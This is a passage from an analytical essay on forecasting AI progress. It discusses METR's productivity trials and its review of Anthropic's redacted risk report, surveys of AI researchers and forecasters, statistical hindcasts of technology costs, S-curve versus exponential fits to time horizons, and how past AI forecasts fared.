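| Later trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by then, and that the trial understates the gain. A developer who expects AI to save a whole day on a task will not want to risk having to do it by hand, so the developers and tasks that AI would help most tend to drop out.

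These trials do not contradict a large speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026, because they tested much older tools and Anthropic's staff use stronger models than the public can. But they show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster, so an average of 12 from a quick poll is very weak evidence. Naam makes a related criticism of the forecasts, arguing that real work lags behind the benchmarks. He uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data.

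### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

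Anthropic has reasons to report either faster or slower progress. METR's findings came out shortly before the company's planned share sale, when signs of rapid progress could attract investors. But under Anthropic's safety policy, progress at twice the earlier rate crosses a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause, which gives the company an incentive to report a lower rate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development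 amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledges that it could lose this access in future if it criticises the cuts. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

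Better records could settle much of the dispute. The most useful would be a dated log of improvements in training. For each improvement, it would record the compute saved at a fixed level of performance, the compute spent on experiments to find it, and whether a person or a model proposed it. If AI is driving the acceleration, improvements should arrive faster for the same amount of experimental compute, and in many parts of training at once, whereas gains caused by reasoning training should be concentrated in that part. METR saw data of roughly this kind, so parts of such a log already exist.

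A company could also run a trial that outsiders cannot, randomly assigning teams to its newest model or to one from six months earlier and comparing how many useful improvements each team finds with the same computing budget. Unlike METR's volunteers, some of whom dropped out, staff would have to stay in the trial. Publishing the results a year later would help rivals less, but by then the models tested would be several generations old.

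## Surveys and expert judgement

Every forecast described so far depends on at least one number that somebody chose, such as Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times human capacity. Surveys ask people when they expect human-level AI or something beyond it, rather than working from measurements. The answers range from the next year or two to the twenty-second century. Some are guesses, while others come with a defined event, a probability and reasons that other people can check.

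### Ninety-five old predictions

The best-known study of predicted dates for human-level AI is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance. A phrase such as "within thirty years" required a judgement call, because it could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away.

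Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

If people were estimating the date of a real event, the predicted wait should shrink as time passes. Someone who expected AI in 1990 would have said "twenty years" in 1970 and "five years" in 1985. A predicted wait that stays near twenty years for decades suggests that something else determines the forecasts. One popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute the date during the forecaster's career.

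Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence, and two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it. Published dates are also a biased sample of opinion, since someone who expects AI in three centuries has little reason to announce it. The study doesn't show that expertise is useless, however. With only 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, it could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points between them, and experts could be more accurate even if their dates are spread out in the same way.

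There are good reasons to expect these forecasts to be poor. Studies of expertise find that experts do best when tasks are repeated, problems can be broken into parts, and they soon learn whether they were right. Experts forecasting human-level AI had never received that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", a known amount of work whose duration a manager can estimate, from "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Forecasts that date AI by the price of computing treat it as pure grind, usually without showing that no new ideas are needed.

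### The Maes–Garreau law

A less flattering theory is that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date fell close to the colleague's seventieth birthday. In 2007 Kevin Kelly used anecdotal evidence to turn this pattern into a law, which he named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date still within the forecaster's lifetime.

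Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The rest were spread widely on both sides, so the test did not confirm the law.

That result counts against the strict version. A looser version, that forecasters place the event somewhere within their lifetimes, is harder to test because the twenty-year habit would produce the same pattern in anyone under about sixty. Comparing forecasters of different ages can separate the strict version from the habit. If both expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should say "fifty years" and a 60-year-old "twenty" under the strict version, whereas under the habit both would say "twenty". Schmidhuber admits he hopes to live to see 2040, which is a reason to be careful with his date, but his case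 alone doesn't show that forecasters in general follow this pattern.

### What AI researchers say

Collections of published predictions favour people who like to publish them, so later studies sent the same questions to a chosen group. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found that the typical respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 came from a conference on building general AI. People who work on general AI presumably think it is achievable fairly soon. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found this effect at three conferences in 2018, where attendees of the one devoted to human-level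 AI gave earlier dates.

The largest surveys try to avoid this by writing to everyone who has published at leading AI conferences. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), got answers from 352 of 1,634 researchers (21%). For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). They kept the invitation vague and offered $50 so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be the only ones to reply. They found no sign of a large bias among those who answered, but such checks cannot reveal the opinions of people who didn't respond.

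Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They asked when two milestones would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines can do this for every occupation.

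| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The two questions went to different people, assigned at random, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause of the gap. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question first asked about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have pictured physical work for one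 question but not the other, or answered about when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year in which the chance of machines being able to do every task would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 2040, 17 years after the survey. The other half estimated the chance for fixed years, and their combined answers reached 50% in 2057, 34 years after the survey. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, and nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts.

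Forecast dates also change between survey rounds, sometimes becoming later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the answers of 49 researchers in 2016 and 2019 and found that their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The change from 2060 to 2047 took only fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same period, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had learned that AI was progressing much faster than they thought, these nearer and clearer milestones should have moved more. Their forecasts of the distant date seem to depend on the general mood at least as much as on particular evidence.

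The 2047 figure is now three years old. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Katja Grace wrote that she had run another round in 2024 and would publish the results soon. She also argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate how robust the method is.

None of these dates is a forecast of a singularity. When the 2023 survey asked about dramatically faster technological progress worldwide, the median respondent gave it a 20% chance of coming within two years of high-level machine intelligence and an 80% chance of coming within thirty. The medians were the same in 2016 and 2022. A researcher could therefore accept 2047 as the date for high-level machine intelligence and still expect dramatically faster progress to come decades later.

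### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. It can ask the same people a question again, so a change in the answers need not be due to a change in who answered. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026.

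The panel forecast when more than half its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median year was 2047.

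The condition "if it happens" is easy to overlook, but it lowers the overall probability. An expert who holds these median views gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 if it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The words "every occupation" may also explain part of the delay, since a single occupation that is hard to automate can push the date back.

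The definition cannot explain all of the twenty-year gap. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. That sounds at least as demanding, so the gap must come mostly from who answered. Short-term results do not show which group to trust, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants in that survey who gave early dates did about as well on the questions about 2025 as those who gave late dates.

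Asking about the panel's future opinion can cause confusion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier question about which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and the institute reported their average answer of 23% for the fastest one as a 23% chance that it would happen. But a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose the fastest scenario and the rest a slower one has not given the fastest scenario a 23% chance. The institute corrected its wording. Panellists do give a probability in the AGI question, but it is still about what the panel will agree on.

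### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with the US public. In August, 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part, and the public's figure was 44% in a repeat in September.

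The 91% is the share of employees who expect the discovery, not the probability that it will happen. If every employee thought the discovery was 60% likely, nearly all of them might say they expect it, but their estimate of its probability would still be 60%. The milestone is also defined more loosely than the panel's. Nobel committees often take decades to honour a discovery, so in 2030 people could still disagree about whether one had reached Nobel level.

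Anthropic employees and the public mostly agree about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a skilled professional would. But nine in ten employees expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if the staff's privileged access to models explained this gap, they should also rate current AI differently from the public. On that reading, the two groups extrapolate different rates of progress from similar views of current AI.

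IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that Anthropic's researchers calculated the economic growth implied by people's answers for 2030. The median was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff, compared with actual US growth of 2.2% last year. If growth continued at the public's median rate, the economy would double in 13 years, and at the staff's rate it would double in a little over four.

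Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, defends the staff's views as an early signal, because the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. That is a good reason to listen to them about AI's effects on office work, but a weaker reason to trust their date for a scientific breakthrough, because they have no more practice than anyone else at forecasting one. They also work for a company whose value depends on expectations of rapid progress, and they hear the same arguments every day.

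### Counting 8,590 predictions

Many news stories about the singularity cite a count of thousands of predictions. The count comes from *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, a page by Dilmegani, an analyst at the research firm AIMultiple. The May 2025 version includes 8,590 predictions, of which 5,288 come from survey respondents, 3,290 from participants on the forecasting site Metaculus and 12 from well-known individuals.

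These people answered different questions. Some predicted when a machine would do every task, others when a program would pass a long Turing test, and Elon Musk when an AI would be smarter than the smartest human. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of the tasks people are paid for doubled the median forecast from 25 years to 50.

The survey by Grace and colleagues shows the problem with averaging such answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about every task, giving a date of 2047, and 774 answered the one about every occupation, giving 2116. The average weighted by the number of people is 2068, but it would have been about 2081 if the two groups had been the same size, even with no change in anyone's views on AI. Neither average is a forecast of when either milestone will be reached.

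The count is also unreliable. The page lists Müller and Bostrom's survey as having 550 participants, but only 170 people answered. Two similar Metaculus questions contribute 1,563 and 1,474 predictions, and many of the same people probably answered both. One of the listed surveys did not ask for a date.

Dilmegani's page gave the result of the 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* then repeated the count and added another error. It reported that the survey suggested AGI by 2040 "at the latest", but the survey's result was the year by which AGI had an even chance of arriving.

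An update from November 2026, *AGI/Singularity* by Dilmegani, corrects the year to 2047 and raises the count to 10,000. Its headline answer is now the late 2020s to early 2030s, which follows the entrepreneurs and the prediction markets, although it says that most surveys of researchers give a 50% chance between 2047 and 2061. Three separate dates, each with its milestone and the people who gave it, would be more informative.

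### From a guess to a judgement

A guess and a careful judgement can produce the same year. Suppose two people both predict 2035. One picks it because it sounds about right. The other defines the system she means, gives it a 60% chance, and explains that she expects time horizons to double every six months and chip supply to keep growing. She has also published forty earlier forecasts with their results. If time horizons stop growing in 2027, that would immediately count against her forecast, while the first person's could go untested until 2035.

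A forecast can be refuted if it names a clear event and a date. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 he had been proved wrong. Forecasters express their uncertainty more honestly when they give a probability, but no single outcome can refute a forecast of 50%. Testing it requires collecting many such forecasts and checking whether about half come true, so a forecaster's record matters more than any single result.

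By this standard, the recent surveys are better than most of the 95 old predictions. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, some of which AI has since done far earlier than respondents predicted. In 2023 respondents gave even odds of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, Navier–Stokes, within about three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of written explanations from the institute's panel, which let outsiders see which assumptions separate fast forecasts from slow ones. It also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement on that scale means that many of the experts must be far wrong.

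### Fresh evidence or the same trends again

A survey adds to a trend line only if the respondents know something that the trend data don't include. Earlier forecasters apparently did not copy each other. A commenter in an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI* looked through the data and found that they rarely cited one another and that many dates looked like individual guesses. The dates still clustered, so people who never consult each other can share a bias, as Modis and Panov may have done with their lists of milestones.

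Today's respondents have mostly read the same news and seen the same charts. In April 2026 the institute's panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, gives 3.4 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Both groups may have reached these figures independently, but the simplest explanation is that they extended the trend. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

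Shared sources make a large sample less informative than it looks. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If the errors in 1,714 respondents' forecasts have a correlation of 0.01, the sample is equivalent to about 95 independent respondents, and at a correlation of 0.1 it is equivalent to about 10. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of human-level AI, because measuring it would require outcomes. Surveying more researchers therefore gives a more precise measure of what researchers think, but may hardly improve the forecast. A forecaster who treats METR's trend and the panel's 3.4 hours as two separate pieces of evidence is probably counting the same evidence twice.

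Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI with no special skill in forecasting, and they treat the effects of wording as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. But they argue that averages of many noisy estimates have been fairly accurate in other fields, and that researchers know the technology and have watched it progress. They want the results used alongside trends in hardware and capabilities, and add that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on". Armstrong and Sotala, who are much more critical of the dates experts predict, agree that judgement is unavoidable. Even a forecast based on computer speed depends on someone's judgement about why speed is what matters.

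The first answer does not help against a shared bias, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. The second is stronger, because experts sometimes depart from the trend. On the seven-month line, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median expert in 2030, although both groups' forecasts for 2026 were close to the line. The experts may know of obstacles that the chart does not show, or they may just be more cautious about later dates. Their written reasons could show which.

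## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Extending a trend is the simplest way to forecast a technology, and researchers can test it by using old data to forecast outcomes that are already known. Scoring individual forecasters is harder, because many never said exactly what would count as success.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One formula is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another is Wright's law, proposed for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. For each year from which a forecast could start, they fitted the formulas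 to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The results were similar because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, which makes the two laws predict the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign. The hindcasts therefore can't show whether costs fall because time passes or because companies produce more. The difference matters for AI, where spending has grown very fast. If Wright's law is correct, progress will slow when production stops growing exponentially, even if the trend has held for decades.

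Nordhaus proposed a formula that combines the two laws. It fitted past costs well but forecast future costs so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. A close fit to past data, like the R² of 0.999 for the lists of milestones, is therefore weak evidence that a curve will forecast well.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error rose by about 0.025 a year. If the root starts at 0.2, for example, it reaches 0.7 after 20 years, so the logarithmic error grows about twelvefold, from 0.04 to 0.49. They expected forecasts of the cost of solar electricity to be off by a factor of two, typically, at 11 years ahead and a factor of five at 21 years.

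### How past noise gives a range

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this kind of test into a method for putting a range around a forecast. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. Shocks therefore accumulate, as they do in Roodman's model of world output. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

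s² = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from errors in the estimated trend, whose effect grows as the trend is extended further.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger, because part of each shock tends to carry over into the next year. When the model included this carry-over, it agreed with the data.

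The paper's example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with K equal to 0.15 and 33 yearly changes in the data. For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket in the formula is 5 + 25/33, or 5.76. The carry-over multiplies the variance by 1.72, so s² is 0.0225 × 5.76 × 1.72, or 0.22, and s is 0.47. The 95% range extends about 2s above and below the central forecast on a logarithmic scale. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 32.1 and the multiplier is 1.85.

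| Years ahead | Central price | s | 95% range | Chance of a price above $0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | 0.47 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 20 | $0.11 | 1.16 | $0.01 to $1.12 | 4% |

The top of the range is about seven times the bottom after five years and about a hundred times after 20. So over a longer period, a forecaster can be more confident that the price will fall but much less certain by how much.

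The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, with K equal to 0.24 over 37 yearly changes. Twenty years ahead, the same calculation gives a 95% range that extends a factor of 37 either side of the central forecast, which is about seven years of progress at the average rate of improvement. A singularity forecast that depends on cheap computing 20 years from now could therefore be off by roughly seven years either way, even if the forecaster knows exactly how much computing is needed.

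Even these ranges may be too narrow for a technology whose future is unknown. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved over their whole record, which a forecaster could not have identified in advance. The 13 they left out included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Even the 53 tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons, though the data there are thin.

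### Kurzweil's predictions and who marks them

Kurzweil has one of the longest records of dated predictions about technology. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct and three as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the study of 95 old AI predictions, asked volunteers to judge the book's predictions for 2009. They rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. When he repeated this with the predictions for 2019, more than half of the ratings were "false".

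Much of the gap comes from the wording of the predictions. One was that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. "Commonly" is vague enough that a judge could call this true because a few such products were on sale, or false because most people weren't wearing them. A forecaster will tend to remember the reading he had in mind or the one that came true. Many sentences in the book also contain several claims, so the score depends on whether a judge marks them together or separately.

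Kurzweil's numerical forecasts leave much less room for interpretation. His forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 missed by a factor of 74 on his own data. According to Modis, Kurzweil also agreed that Moore's law would level off, reaching the end of its S-curve before 2020. The number of transistors on the largest chips kept growing after that.

### Modis's ceilings

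The same test should apply to sceptics who predict a slowdown. In his 2012 chapter, Modis used figures to argue that several of Kurzweil's trends were already levelling off.

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US internet users | Ceiling of 72% already reached | Over 90% of the population |
| EU internet users | Little growth beyond 67% | Over 90% of the population |
| Internet users elsewhere | Ceiling of 33% in ten years | About 70% in 2025 |
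| Transistors per chip | Less than 8 times the 2012 level | About 11 times by 2022 |
| US economic growth | Slower and slower from 2013 | About 2% in 2013, 2.8% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 |

The internet forecast missed by the widest margin. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 6 billion people were online in 2025. Even if that included everyone in the US and the EU, about 5.2 billion of the 7.4 billion people elsewhere were online. Modis had allowed for more growth once poorer countries built the infrastructure, but he expected a decade of slow growth first. Instead, the number of users worldwide roughly doubled in the decade after he wrote.

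His transistor forecast was partly right. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022. That is three and a half doublings in ten years, or one every 2.9 years, so growth did slow from the traditional pace of one every two years. But transistor counts passed his ceiling and showed no sign of levelling off, and chips made of several joined pieces have since held many more.

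Modis found that an S-curve fitted US output three times as well as an exponential, with a midpoint at about 2013. After the midpoint of an S-curve, the amount added each year shrinks, so percentage growth should fall steadily. US growth has been lower than in the decades after the Second World War, but it has not kept falling since 2013.

Modis also had a clear success in forecasting AIDS deaths. An S-curve he fitted to US data up to 1988 implied that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. By his account, later figures confirmed that the rise was essentially complete by 1995. Deaths then fell as medication improved, a decline the curve did not include. S-curves can forecast well, but the ceiling depends heavily on the data used. Modis's curve for world population since 1900 was already flattening, but when he fitted the whole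 period since the time of Christ, in 50-year steps, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion people.

### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which challenged METR's claim that time horizons grow exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve's typical error was about five minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential.

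Ge and colleagues' comparison favours the S-curve because of how they measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a model with a horizon of a few seconds counts as much as one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the early models barely affect the fit and a handful from 2025 determine its shape. Their curve also has three adjustable numbers, while an exponential has two. They acknowledge that the scores of the different models are not fully comparable.

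The forecast gives no figure for the ceiling, but GPT-5's result limits how high it could be. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's midpoint and had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, according to METR. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so a curve through GPT-5's result has to level off below about four and a half hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.6*), four days before the date on the preprint. METR published the model's time horizon on 20 February. The first figure was 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, and METR soon corrected it to 12 hours. Both are far above the ceiling.

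The comparison needs adjusting because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had changed the tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it comes to about seven hours. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts below that, at 5.3 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the figure was, according to Lee. The model probably exceeded the ceiling, but the measurement alone does not prove it.

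An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already cast doubt on the curve. In December 2025 METR estimated its horizon on the original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). The central estimate was slightly above the ceiling implied by the curve, but Ge and colleagues did not include the model.

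They also proposed a more elaborate explanation, in which a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason, each following its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. When one factor slows as the other speeds up, the product can look exponential for years. Under this explanation, growth ends unless somebody finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

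This version stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6's result could not show which was more accurate. Both forecasts were too low. Doubling GPT-5's 3.6-hour horizon on the revised tasks every seven months gives about 11 hours for the best model by July, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May. Ge and colleagues had said they were only showing that a plateau was plausible, not making a rigorous forecast. Their argument that growth depends on new breakthroughs may still be right, but their dates for the slowdown have been inaccurate.

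Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the Wharton curve first in a list of failed forecasts of levelling off. The list also includes UN projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising and official energy outlooks that repeatedly showed solar power growth stalling. These failures are hand-picked, so they do not show how often such forecasts go wrong. The post also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h.

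The post suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, this rule gives a chance of x/(T + x) that it ends within the next x years. For AI progress since 2019, the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But if the current trend began with the first reasoning models, about a year and a half before the Wharton paper, the chance is 2/3.5, or 57%. People who disagree about whether reasoning models started a new trend will therefore get different forecasts from the rule.

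### Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress that others can score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model got about 50%. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and overestimated progress in recognising deliberately distorted images.

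A larger survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. The AI Futures Project says respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra scored her own answers and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

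| Forecast made | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| August 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Winter 2024–25 | One benchmark in the survey, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| January 2026 | Longest 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 12 hours by February |

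The revenue forecast comes from the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. Their grading also shows that it can be hard to establish what a forecast was. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of their April 2025 model. But the graph they published at the time contained an error, and the horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace that graph showed. The scenario was therefore on schedule if the model counts as the forecast, but about 50% too fast if the published graph does.

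The last row is Cotra's forecast, made on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Five weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours. She then guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that her METR colleagues could build suitable tasks fast enough to measure it. Several people can also work on different parts of a large project at once, so it is unclear whether a task that takes one person a year is any harder than a series of shorter ones. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure, so a forecast can become impossible to score if AI improves faster than the tests.

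Forecasters have erred in both directions. The largest errors in the table are underestimates, and forecasters have also tended to underestimate revenue. Their forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were much closer, perhaps because they had learned from the surprises of 2022 and 2023 to expect fast progress. Forecasts of how well AI does real work seem to have been too high, since Naam found that reliable performance inside OpenAI has lagged behind them. Moving every date earlier to correct for past underestimates of benchmark scores could therefore make forecasts of automation worse.

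At least one forecast of a slowdown is still unresolved. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning became a sizable share of all compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. Unlike a curve fitted to past horizons alone, this forecast includes a cause, so spending records could help test it even before growth slows.

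### Good records and unprecedented events

No technology in the hindcasts has gone through anything like a singularity, which is some evidence that explosive breaks are rare. If each of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies had independently had a 5% chance of such a break during the period its data cover, the chance of seeing none would be only about 7%. But those who expect a singularity argue that AI is different because, unlike polyethylene or solar panels, it can do research. The cost histories of other technologies provide little evidence about whether that is true.

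The AI forecasts are a closer match, but most of them looked only a year or two ahead. Exponential and hyperbolic curves can give nearly the same forecasts over such a short period, so accurate results do not show which curve to extend. Even a long record can mislead. Von Foerster's curve outperformed professional population projections for decades before it failed.

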